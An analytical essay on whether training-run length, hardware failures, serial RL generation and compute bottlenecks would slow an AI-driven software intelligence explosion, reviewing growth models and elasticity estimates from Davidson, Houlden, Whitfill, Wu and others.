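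Measurements from real clusters show that signal delays are not yet a serious problem. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at Meta and elsewhere, describes a cluster that fills several buildings. A message between buildings takes 30 times as long as one within a rack. To limit these delays, the engineers keep each copy of the model within one building or part of one, so that only the copies' combined results have to travel further. A normal step on this cluster takes about 20 seconds, hundreds of times longer than even Epoch AI's slower estimate of the minimum. OpenAI's largest clusters use a simpler network, which can connect about 131,000 GPUs through two layers of switches. *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (OpenAI, 2026) reports almost no congestion in the core of this network.

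### Failures and restarts

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph left out hardware failures, which have turned out to be a more pressing problem at 100,000 chips. In ordinary synchronous training, every chip has to finish a step before any can start the next, so one failure stops them all. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes. A restart takes up to ten minutes, because the system has to find a replacement, reconnect all the chips and load the last saved copy of the model. Reconnection alone takes 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. If each restart takes the full ten minutes, eight minutes in every 18 remain for training, or 44%.

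At the same failure rate per chip, the 200,000 chips in the worked example would have a failure every nine minutes. A ten-minute restart would not finish before the next failure, so a laboratory could not complete the 167-day run without a better way to recover.

Meta restarts only the copy of the model that was using the broken chip while the other copies keep training. The restarted copy fetches the current parameters from the others and contributes nothing to its first step, after which all copies match again. This reduces the stall from ten minutes to three and raises effective training time to 80%, so work that should take 100 days would take 125 instead of 227. The engineers calculated effective training time from stalls they measured on 98,000 GPUs, but they checked the effect on the model's quality on only 256, where they found no significant harm.

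Google reports using a similar method in a production run. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), hardware failures interrupted training several times an hour, but the system continued with fewer chips and lost tens of seconds each time, down from ten minutes or more. The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) gives a comparable figure of 97% for Gemini 1.0, a smaller run. Google has therefore been losing a little more time to failures as its runs grow, but even perfect hardware would have shortened the Gemini 2.5 run by less than 7%.

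Networks fail as well. OpenAI's new network protocol sends each message over hundreds of paths and stops using a broken path within microseconds, while an ordinary network can take tens of seconds to stabilize after a failure. During the training of one recent frontier model, OpenAI's staff rebooted four network switches without warning the team running it.

Some faults are hard to notice, such as when a chip keeps running but returns wrong numbers. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions of this kind to seven machines, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. For more obvious faults, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that automatic checks found most causes in between two seconds and a minute, while standard software waits about ten minutes before it times out. AI agents now do some of the monitoring too. At OpenAI they succeed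 at 79% of such tasks, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Good monitoring can save a laboratory from losing days to an unnoticed fault, but it can't speed up a run that has no faults.

### Why reinforcement learning runs differ

In pretraining, the whole passage is available from the start, so the chips can process all its tokens in parallel. In RL, the model has to generate its own attempts one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. At 100 tokens a second, an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes about 17 minutes. It takes longer if the model has to wait for a program to compile, tests to run or a website to respond. More chips let a laboratory generate more attempts in parallel, but each attempt takes about as long as before.

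Generation also uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu assumed a utilization of 5% to 20% for RL in their main text, but only 1% to 10% in their appendix. On the 200,000 H100s in the example, an RL stage of 10^26 FLOP would take 29 days at 20% utilization and 117 days at 5%. An RL stage that uses a tenth of pretraining's computation can therefore take most of the time that pretraining does.

The slowest attempts cause much of the waste. In synchronous RL, the model finishes a full batch of attempts and the training procedure updates the parameters before the next batch begins. If most attempts take ten minutes and a few take an hour, many chips are idle for 50 minutes of every hour. *Part II: ROLL Flash* (2025) reports that generating attempts typically takes over 70% of RL training time, and that adding GPUs does little to speed up the slow ones. Most large-scale RL was still synchronous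 in mid-2026, according to *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

Asynchronous RL removes the wait by having some chips generate attempts continuously while others update the model with whatever has finished. But by the time a long attempt ends, the model has changed, so the data is out of date. To correct for this, the training procedure can weight each attempt by how likely the current model would be to produce it, compared with the old one. This weight is the product of the ratios for each token, so small differences compound. If the current model is 1% more likely to produce each token, the weight after 1,000 tokens is about 21,000, and a single attempt can outweigh the rest of the batch. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this instability and proposes a limit on the weights. In tests with Qwen3 models, including a simulated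 asynchronous set-up in which longer answers were more out of date, the limit worked better than existing methods.

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates two sources of staleness, the updates that happen while the model is still writing an attempt and those that happen while the finished attempt waits to be used in training. Better scheduling can reduce the waiting. In tests on six sets of mathematics problems, a method that controls staleness in this way learned better than unfiltered asynchronous RL and kept its speed advantage.

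Scheduling can't do much about the other part. If an attempt takes an hour and the model updates every ten minutes, the attempt is six updates old by the time it ends. A laboratory that wants 1,000 updates from hour-long attempts needs at least 1,000 hours, or 42 days, with synchronous RL, however many chips the laboratory has. If training tolerates data that is four updates old, the laboratory can update every 15 minutes and finish in about ten days. To go faster, it has to accept older data, speed up the attempts, or train on shorter tasks. Shorter tasks would poorly suit a company that wants its models to handle work that takes days.

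### Optimizations written by AI

AI systems have already slightly shortened at least one production run. AlphaEvolve is a coding agent that repeatedly proposes programs, tests them automatically and builds on the best. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the agent found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication in the software that trains Gemini. The change made that piece of code, or kernel, 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which would be about 1.7 days in the 167-day example.

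The two percentages imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved about 5%. An agent would have to improve many kernels to make a large difference. That may be possible, because Google DeepMind also found that AlphaEvolve cut kernel optimization from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

The largest published gains come from models other than Gemini. Google DeepMind's update a year later, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, but gives no new figure for Gemini. Experts had probably given Klarna's code much less attention than Gemini's. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that the company uses AI-written kernels in production to train and run the models that select advertisements, and that development time fell from weeks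 to hours.

OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten the kernels the company uses to serve models to customers. RL runs spend most of their time generating text, which is the same job as serving, so the same improvements could shorten them. More efficient serving would also free chips for training.

### What software, hardware and waiting each account for

Very little of a pretraining run is serial today. Unavoidable signal delays account for about half a day of the example's 167 days. Software can reduce the arithmetic and the time chips spend idle, and the laboratory can use such an improvement as soon as it trusts the new software. Everything else depends on how many chips the laboratory has and how fast they are. For a run of this size, adding chips should keep shortening the run until the cluster has several hundred thousand.

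RL on long tasks has a much larger serial part. Suppose that the 167 days of pretraining come before the 42 days of synchronous RL described above, and that most of each hour-long attempt is spent waiting for tools. RL then takes a fifth of the total time. The software improvements cut pretraining to 29 days, and doubling the number of chips cuts it to 15, but RL still takes 42 days, which is three quarters of the new total. Asynchronous training with data up to four updates old would cut RL to ten days and the whole run to 25. After that, more chips would shorten only the pretraining.

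## Growth models that include retraining

A laboratory can use a gain in training efficiency to shorten a run or to train a better model, but it cannot use the same gain for both. Davidson estimated how much continually shortening runs would slow progress in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note. It is the most direct answer from the compounding-loop side to the claim that large runs will limit the pace of research. Davidson concluded that retraining could make acceleration take anywhere from 20% longer to about three times as long.

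### How many doublings it takes to double the pace

Davidson used a standard growth model from economics, in which research improves a technology and each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give the equations. Leaving out some constants, they are

dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = L^α × C^(1−α).

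S is the level of AI software, which covers everything that improves AI apart from more compute. R is research effort, which combines cognitive labour L with experimental compute C, and α is the weight of labour. The exponent λ is below 1 because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The larger β is, the more quickly ideas get harder to find.

Once AI does all the research, L grows in proportion to S, because better software lets the same chips do more research work. If C stays fixed, the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(λα − β). Progress therefore accelerates if λα is larger than β, and the pace doubles every

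N = 1 / (λα − β)

doublings of software. With λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.12, N is 5.6, which Davidson and Houlden round to five. Davidson thinks N could be as low as two or higher than ten.

Much depends on β, which Davidson and Houlden estimate indirectly. They define r = λα/β as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so progress accelerates only if r is above 1. They start with an estimate of r = 1.4 for computer vision and raise it to about 4, because better training also makes models more capable and fine-tuning and prompting add gains. They then cut it to 1.2, partly because compute would stop growing and ideas get harder to find as software approaches its limits.

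The figure of five doublings assumes an r of 2.5, which is close to Davidson and Houlden's median for cases in which progress accelerates. They consider those cases about 60% likely. At their overall median of 1.2, the pace would double only once every 20 doublings, and a very small further decline in r would cause progress to start slowing down.

### Spending a doubling on a shorter run

Davidson then splits the cycle into two steps, improving the software and retraining the AI. To double the pace of the cycle, a laboratory has to halve the time each step takes. Five doublings of software, all used to train better AI researchers, halve the time needed for further software improvements. The laboratory uses a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the compute, which halves the length of the training run. The pace therefore doubles after every six doublings of software instead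 of every five.

The penalty is much larger if progress would otherwise have accelerated very fast. If one doubling of software were enough to double the pace, the laboratory would need a second doubling to halve the length of the training run, so half of its gains would go into shorter runs. The table also shows how retraining affects the total time until the model's endpoint, where software becomes infinite. If the first doubling takes time T and each later one takes k times as long as the one before, with k = 2^(−1/N), the total time is T / (1 − k).

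| Doublings that double the pace, without retraining | With retraining | Extra doublings | Extra time to the endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100% | 71% |
| 2 | 3 | 50% | 42% |
| 5 | 6 | 20% | 19% |
| 10 | 11 | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 21 | 5% | 5% |

Retraining thus hardly matters if the acceleration is gradual, and it takes the most away from the scenarios that would have been fastest.

In the earlier twelve-month example, using the first doubling to halve the training run saves 1.5 months. Using it to improve the AI researchers instead cuts the nine months of research by about 13%, or 1.2 months. A laboratory that never shortened its runs would need about eight doublings, rather than six, to get the cycle down to six months. Eth and Davidson point out that a laboratory can also split a large gain between shorter runs and more effective compute. If algorithms become 30 times more efficient,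 it can cut a two-month run to 20 days and still train with ten times as much effective compute.

However, one extra doubling of software may not be enough to halve the length of a training run. Davidson and Houlden measure software in units of research labour, and they estimate that doubling training efficiency is equivalent to about two doublings in those units, because the model becomes smarter and also needs less compute to run. Halving a run takes one doubling of training efficiency, so by their own conversion it should take two extra doublings of software. The pace of progress would then double every seven doublings of software instead of every six. That is 40% more than the five needed when retraining is ignored, though the conclusion that progress accelerates still holds.

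### A sudden start with long runs

Davidson also built two spreadsheets to see what would happen if full automation arrived while runs were still long. In both, a laboratory has just finished a training run of 100 days and 10^29 FLOP, which produced an AI that can do all its AI research. From then on, algorithms become twice as efficient about every month, which Davidson puts at roughly ten times today's pace. In the spreadsheet without retraining, all the compute goes to research, and every new algorithm immediately makes the AI researchers more productive. In the spreadsheet with retraining, half the compute goes to research and half to training the existing AI further, so new algorithms help only as the new training accumulates.

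The long original run makes this slow at first. The half of the cluster used for training performs 3 × 10^28 FLOP in 60 days. Training efficiency rises fourfold in that time, so each FLOP counts for about two on average, and the AI's total training grows from 1 × 10^29 to only 1.6 × 10^29 effective FLOP. The total reaches 2.5 × 10^29 after 100 days and 1.3 × 10^30 after 200. (Davidson's text mentions a hundredfold increase by then, but these figures, from the same note, give a thirteenfold increase.) The AI's productivity rises in line with the total, so progress speeds up once the new training outweighs the original run.

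The next table gives the months from full automation to the endpoint. The endpoint is a convenient way to compare the scenarios, though Davidson expects software to reach some other limit before it becomes infinitely good.

| Doublings that double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, 100-day original run | With retraining, 30-day original run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
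| 2 | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion take 3 to 3.5 times as long if it starts from 100-day runs, and 2 to 2.5 times as long if it starts from 30-day runs. The last row also assumes a much faster start, with an initial doubling time of half a month instead of 1.1 to 1.4 months, so the number of doublings only partly explains its low figures. Davidson concluded from these results that an explosion would probably take more than ten months if the laboratory started from 100-day runs, but could be considerably faster if runs had already shortened to a month or less.

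The 20% estimate is much lower because it assumes that runs shorten steadily as research speeds up. By the time software progress was ten times faster, a 100-day run would have shrunk to about ten days. The laboratory would have used more than three doublings to shorten its runs before full automation, while AI was gradually taking over the work. In the spreadsheets, it has used none of them by that point, and its AI still depends on a long run from the slow period. Whether the slowdown from retraining is 20% or a factor of three therefore depends mostly on how suddenly automation arrives.

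There is little public evidence so far that laboratories are shortening their frontier-scale runs. Outside observers still estimated that these runs took three to four months in 2026, although AI was already doing a good deal of the research. But if AI has sped up progress by only 50%, the 20% estimate would imply runs of about two months instead of three, and outside observers might easily miss that difference.

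Part of the threefold slowdown may come from how the spreadsheets divide compute. If research speed is proportional to compute, giving half of the cluster to training would double the time to the endpoint even if new algorithms took effect instantly. Davidson also writes that software would initially double in 35 days in both spreadsheets, which is hard to reconcile with one of them having only half as much research compute. So waiting for training could have a smaller effect than the table suggests.

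Ege Erdil made a version where the laboratory must train every new model from scratch, but Davidson mentions it without reporting the results. This requirement would probably reduce progress most in the early months, when the original run still makes up most of the AI's total training. After 200 days the original run is only a thirteenth of the total, so starting again loses much less.

### What the estimates take for granted

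Davidson assumes that a laboratory can always turn a gain in efficiency into a shorter run, and says that retraining could slow an explosion much more if training does not parallelise well enough. Given the engineering limits, the assumption probably holds for a while. In the earlier example of reinforcement learning on hour-long tasks, the RL stage still took ten days when run asynchronously. A 100-day run can halve three times before it gets close to ten days. If the pace of progress doubles with every six doublings of software efficiency, the laboratory would by then have improved its software about 260,000-fold (2^18). If the pace doubles with every two, the improvement would be only 64-fold. A minimum run length would therefore start to matter very late in a gradual explosion but quite early in a fast one.

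Laboratories also have to want shorter runs. Eth and Davidson say that the length of a run depends on weighing an early finish against the current and near-future price of computing power. In an explosion a new model would soon be out of date, so they expect laboratories to favour finishing early much more heavily. The optimal run length of 1/g from Sevilla and colleagues supports this. If software doubles every month, the longest worthwhile run is about 44 days, so the laboratory in Davidson's spreadsheets would have a strong reason not to start another 100-day run.

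In the 20% estimate, the laboratory does no research while it retrains, but Davidson acknowledges that in reality the two would overlap. Overlap would delay the slowdown from retraining but not remove it. In the twelve-month example, the training run would not affect the interval between models until research was three times faster. After that, the laboratory would again have to halve both research time and training time to double the pace of new models.

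The spreadsheet with retraining leaves out improvements that need no retraining. Davidson lists better prompting, better tools, and running a model at lower numerical precision so that the same chips can run more copies. Fine-tuning may also count. A real laboratory would combine such gains with new training, so its progress would fall between the columns of the table. If it takes three doublings to double the pace and the original run took 100 days, the range would be five to 16 months.

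It is hard to say where in that range the answer lies. Davidson and Houlden raised their estimate of r by 45% to allow for gains of this kind, but cautioned that they might diminish steeply if the base model stayed the same. Judging by Ivanov's figures for open models, progress without a better base model continued at about half the usual pace. But much of that progress came from RL, which may require large runs even when pretraining is skipped.

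### The time for one trip round the loop

Eth and Davidson also look at the training runs on their own. If every run takes k times as long as the last, with k below 1, an endless series of runs takes a finite time, equal to the length of the first run divided by 1 − k. Starting from a two-month run, the series takes 20 months if each run is 10% shorter than the last, and eight months if each is 25% shorter. Software research also has to keep accelerating, and they concede that it may be impossible to do both, because a laboratory might have to give up so much efficiency to shorten its runs that progress would stop accelerating. This problem does not arise in the 20% estimate, which is based on the assumption that halving a run's length always uses up one doubling of efficiency, however short the run already is.

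*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), another Forethought publication, argues that most growth models neglect the generation time, which is the time from one AI system to its successor. If every generation takes a month, only twelve fit in a year, so capability at the end of the year is finite even if each generation improves on the last by a larger factor than the one before. A mathematical singularity, in which capability goes to infinity by a fixed date, requires the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero. If it does, a singularity occurs even if each generation adds only the same amount of capability as the last.

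The usual equations don't show this because they let improvements feed back continuously. Many of them have the form dA/dt = kA^r, where A is the AI's capability and r is an exponent, not Davidson and Houlden's measure of returns. When r is above 1, growth is faster than exponential and always ends in a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that faster-than-exponential growth doesn't have to end in one. If dA/dt = A × log A, growth is also faster than exponential, but capability stays finite at every date. According to the paper, a period of faster-than-exponential progress should end when laboratories can no longer reduce the generation time.

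A minimum run length therefore rules out the endpoint in Davidson's tables, but may still allow extremely fast progress. In the series where runs shrink by a quarter each time, a ten-day minimum would take effect after seven runs, or just under seven months. The laboratory could then train a new model every ten days, or about 36 a year. Software efficiency would grow by a factor of about 70 billion in a year if each model doubled it, and by a factor of 31 if each added 10%. Once runs are this short, progress depends more on how much a laboratory can learn between them than on shortening them further.

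### How later models treat large runs

Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate how fast and how large an explosion would be. Their model starts with AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. In their model, this initially makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8, while compute stays fixed. Returns to research then fall gradually to zero as software approaches its limits, which they put 6 to 16 powers of ten away. They ran the model many times, with and without retraining, drawing values at random from their ranges.

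| Progress at recent rates | Packed into a year, without retraining | With retraining | Packed into four months, without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 56% | 57% | 41% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 17% | 19% | 12% | 14% |

Surprisingly, retraining makes very fast progress slightly more likely. The two-point difference is too small to take seriously, since even Davidson and Houlden's main results differ by a point from the figures without retraining in this table. But retraining also does little to hinder fast progress in this model because they assume that laboratories shorten their runs as progress accelerates and lengthen them again as it slows. Retraining therefore makes both the acceleration and the later slowdown more gradual, and every simulated explosion does slow down, because returns eventually fall below 1.

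They also do not account for the efficiency gains the laboratory would need to shorten its training runs to match the initial speedup. To keep up with an eightfold jump, a three-month run would have to shrink to about eleven days, which takes three doublings of training efficiency. Davidson and Houlden say that their estimate of the initial speedup already allows for training time. But they base it mostly on surveys of researchers and a simple economic model, and none of the methods they describe calculates the effect of run length separately. Their result is good evidence that retraining matters little once runs have adapted, but it is weaker evidence about the sudden start in Davidson's spreadsheets.

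In another version of their model, AI's contribution builds up over five years, which would give laboratories time to shorten their training runs. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%. However, they also used higher returns and more distant limits in that version, and did not include retraining.

The newest of these models, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), does not include training runs. It considers AI that can do some research tasks but not others. Capability is the share of tasks the AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it gets done on those tasks per unit of compute. In the model, progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour is spread over more and more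 tasks.

The condition for efficiency is that it must grow faster than research effort. Tadepalli estimates continuous growth rates of 0.92 a year for efficiency and 0.86 for research effort, a ratio of 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. The corresponding ratio for capability is 3.45. Both conditions hold in 49% of 200,000 random draws from the plausible ranges, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Uncertainty about efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, Tadepalli finds.

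Compute in this model means only the chips that run AI researchers. Tadepalli says the model cannot show when a shortage of compute for training or experiments would prevent an explosion, and calls experimental compute one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Adding training runs to the model would mainly change how fast an explosion unfolds, if Davidson is right about retraining, but adding experiments could change whether one happens.

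Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a data obstacle that made every step 50% longer would delay the explosion, but each step would still take less time than the one before. Steps of 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, for example, would become 18, 9, 4.5 and 2.25. The same argument applies to training runs only if they keep getting shorter along with everything else. If each step instead included a training run that always took three months, the steps would take 15, 9, 6 and 4.5 months, and no later step could take less than three.

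The same essay acknowledges that an explosion could also fail because some advances depend on compute, as Josephson described. If software progress would be half as fast with training compute held constant, r would be half as large, which the essay says "could very plausibly block" an explosion. In Davidson and Houlden's equations, halving r from 2.5 to 1.25 means that the pace doubles every 17 doublings instead of every five or six. That is a far larger effect than retraining, which adds one or two doublings. Halving r from 1.2 to 0.6 means that progress slows down from the beginning. However, their estimate already includes part of this reduction, since they lowered r from about 3 to 1.7 because the scale of the hardware would stay fixed.

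## Economic estimates of how far research labour can replace compute

Davidson and Houlden's equations multiply labour by compute, so extra researchers always speed up progress, even if the laboratory gets no more chips. Proponents of the bottleneck-shift view think that without more chips, extra researchers would eventually have nothing useful to do. Economists have a standard formula for how soon that point comes.

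### How fixed compute limits the pace

The formula is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

Y = [γ × C^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

In AI research, Y is the pace of software progress, C is research compute and L is research labour, each as a multiple of today's level. The weight γ sets how much compute matters relative to labour at the start, and ρ determines how easily compute and labour can replace each other. The elasticity of substitution is 1 / (1 − ρ).

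If ρ is above zero, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If ρ is zero, the elasticity is 1 and the function becomes C^γ × L^(1−γ), which is Davidson and Houlden's version. If ρ is below zero, the inputs are complements and fixed compute puts a ceiling on progress. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to nothing, which leaves

Y = γ^(1/ρ).

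With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's pace, no matter how many researchers the laboratory has or how capable they are. With ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is 5.7 times today's pace. The table shows the pace of progress for different amounts of labour, with compute fixed and equal weights.

| ρ | Elasticity | Twice the labour | 10 times | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Ceiling |
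|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none |

Davidson uses equal weights throughout Forethought's essay on compute bottlenecks and treats the choice of weights as less important than ρ, but it makes a large difference to the ceiling. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of what AI companies spend on research, and a company that spends its money well will divide it roughly according to the weights. With γ at two thirds, the ceilings of 32 and 5.7 fall to 7.6 and 2.8.

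Progress may fail to accelerate even if there is no ceiling. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) averaged Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research and got 1.40 for λ, the returns to research effort, and 1.01 for β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Because λ is larger than β, progress in their calculation, which ignores compute for simplicity, accelerates and becomes ten times faster in about a year and a half. If compute has a weight of two thirds and ρ is zero, only a third of λ counts, which is 0.47, so progress slows down from the start. Labour would need a weight of at least 72% for progress to accelerate. Ho and Whitfill made the same adjustment to their own estimates of the returns to research, and all of them fell below the threshold for acceleration.

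### The comparison with manufacturing

Nobody had measured ρ for AI research when this debate began, so Epoch AI used an estimate from US manufacturing. In a passage that Davidson quotes, it cited Oberfield and Raval's 2014 finding that the elasticity between labour and capital in that sector is 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI concluded that a software-driven acceleration would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson was not sure where the tenfold figure came from, but the ceiling of 5.7 suggests a similar limit.

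Davidson defines a software intelligence explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year, without more hardware. If software progress is now about threefold a year, that increase would take ten and a half years at the current pace, so the pace would have to average more than ten times today's. Ceilings of 5.7 and 7.6, the latter from a two-thirds weight on compute, rule this out, while a ceiling of 32 allows it.

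Davidson's main reply is that an estimate from factories is weak evidence about AI research. Economists usually estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would raise the ratio of labour to compute by several orders of magnitude. In the table, doubling the labour speeds up progress by 38% if ρ is −0.4 and by 41% if it is zero, a difference that would be very hard to detect in factory data. With 1,000 times the labour, progress speeds up by a factor of 4.9 or 32 for the same values of ρ. This is a good reason to distrust Epoch AI's figure, but it does not show that the true value is higher.

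Other replies do suggest a higher value. Estimates over longer periods tend to show weaker bottlenecks, possibly because companies eventually invent production methods that suit the inputs they have. Factories take years to do this, but Davidson thinks fast automated researchers might reorganise AI research in days or weeks. However, they might also need experiments to find out which new methods work. Factory data also shows the effect of more workers but not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

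AI laboratories can also save compute in ways that factories can't. They can run small experiments, stop bad ones early and design better ones, whereas a washing-machine manufacturer can't learn much from making machines a thousandth of the usual size. They can also work on improvements that need few experiments, such as better tools for an existing model. The CES function treats research as limited by its scarcest input. Davidson thinks there may instead be several ways to make progress, only one of which has to avoid the compute bottleneck.

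Davidson points out that labour could in principle replace compute entirely, since a limitless supply of AI researchers could do the arithmetic of an experiment in their heads. Davidson acknowledges that this would not be feasible in practice. The example isn't much help, because automated researchers also run on chips and would use far more computation than the experiment itself.

Based on conversations with AI researchers about what abundant labour could do, Davidson finds it implausible that the ceiling on research pace is below ten times today's pace, and somewhat implausible that it is below 30 times. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, above nearly all the economic estimates he was told of, which run from −1.2 to −0.15. He acknowledges that a sceptic can accept a low ceiling instead. He concludes that compute is unlikely to stop an explosion early on but could well do so later,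 and gives a 10–40% chance that one happens despite compute bottlenecks. He also says the exact value of ρ within his range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That seems too strong, because with 1,000 times the labour, research is already three times as fast if ρ is 0 as if it is −0.2.

### Compute or near-frontier experiments

Davidson's most relevant reply for large training runs is that researchers need experiments, and chips are only a means of running them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Software progress then increases both labour and the number of experiments. With ρ at −0.4, ten times the labour makes progress 2.4 times as fast, but ten times the labour and ten times the experiments make it ten times as fast. When both inputs grow by the same factor,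 the output of the CES function grows by that factor too, whatever the value of ρ.

The counterargument is that better algorithms also move the frontier, so near-frontier experiments have to become more capable too. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, define E, the number of these experiments that a laboratory can run, much as Davidson does, but with research compute in place of total compute and a variable x in place of the fixed 100:

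E = x × (research compute / training compute).

The factor x reflects how well researchers can extrapolate. If an experiment at a thousandth of the size of the frontier run is reliable enough, x is 1,000. In the table, x is 100 and the laboratory has three times as much research compute as training compute.

| Case | Research compute (FLOP) | Largest run (FLOP) | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 × 10^27 | 1 × 10^27 | 300 |
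| Algorithms twice as efficient, better frontier model | 3 × 10^27 | 1 × 10^27 | 300 |
| Algorithms twice as efficient, equally good frontier model | 3 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 | 600 |

In the middle row, effective research compute doubles to 6 × 10^27 FLOP, but the effective size of the largest run also doubles, so E stays the same. The laboratory can run more experiments only if it stops improving its frontier model for a while, in which case it would also finish the largest run in half the time on the same cluster. Automated researchers could also increase E by finding ways to extrapolate from smaller experiments, which would raise x.

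Chan and colleagues, including Davidson and Eth, give the counterargument considerable weight. They write that the limited data suggests a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier runs grow, and that better algorithms alone do not solve this problem. They consider it unclear whether experiments do need proportionally more compute.

### Estimates from four laboratories

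Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to estimate the elasticity from AI companies themselves. They also worked out what it would mean for an explosion if AI could replace human researchers while all the hardware stayed fixed:

| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ is larger than β |
| Exactly 1 | Labour's weight times λ is larger than β |
| Below 1 | β is negative |

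If β were negative, each discovery would make the next one easier, and human researchers alone could cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, so in their model an explosion is possible if the elasticity is above 1 and very unlikely if it is below 1.

They inferred the elasticity from how companies respond to prices. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. A company that does its research as cheaply as possible will then use 2^σ times as much compute per employee, where σ is the elasticity. If the elasticity is 2, it will use four times as much compute per employee, and if the elasticity is zero, it will use the same amount as before.

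Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with one observation per company per year. They report 27 observations, although the year ranges they list for the four companies add up to only 25. With compute as the input, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes. With near-frontier experiments as the input, they estimated −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is well within the margin of error of zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

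The same history can lead to opposite conclusions because the price of a FLOP fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of a FLOP falls to a quarter, the largest run becomes 16 times as large, and a laboratory goes from spending equal amounts on compute and staff to spending twice as much on compute as on staff. If compute is the input, its price fell to a quarter and the laboratory uses eight times as much per employee, so the elasticity is 1.5 (because 4^1.5 is 8). If near-frontier experiments are the input, each costs four times as much and the laboratory can run half as many per employee, so the elasticity is 0.5 (because 4^0.5 is 2).

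Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different samples and methods:

| Sample or method | Elasticity with compute as the input | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Only wage differences that follow local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

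They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case, but the estimate of 0.89 is below 1, and under their conditions a value below 1 makes an explosion very unlikely. The gap between 0.89 and 1 is small enough that it could be due to chance. The evidence that labour and compute are substitutes therefore depends on how one measures the price of compute.

The estimates for near-frontier experiments are more consistent but not very precise. Whitfill and Wu give a standard error of 0.42 once they allow for guesswork in the data, which implies a 95% range of roughly −0.9 to 0.7. Epoch AI's figure from manufacturing is just inside that range.

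### The assumption about research compute

Whitfill and Wu had no data on how much compute each laboratory used for research. They assumed that every laboratory, in every year, spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute, which is the ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI's 2024 spending. This assumption keeps E constant, so with an x of 100, every laboratory could run 33 near-frontier experiments in 2014 and the same number in 2024. They warn that this could make their estimate for near-frontier experiments badly wrong.

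If research compute is always a third of training compute, then training compute determines research compute exactly. The version with near-frontier experiments controls for training compute, so it can only explain the number of employees. The −0.10 means that, for a given amount of training compute, laboratories had about 0.1% more staff for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute. It contains no independent information about how many experiments they ran, which is a more serious problem than rough measurement.

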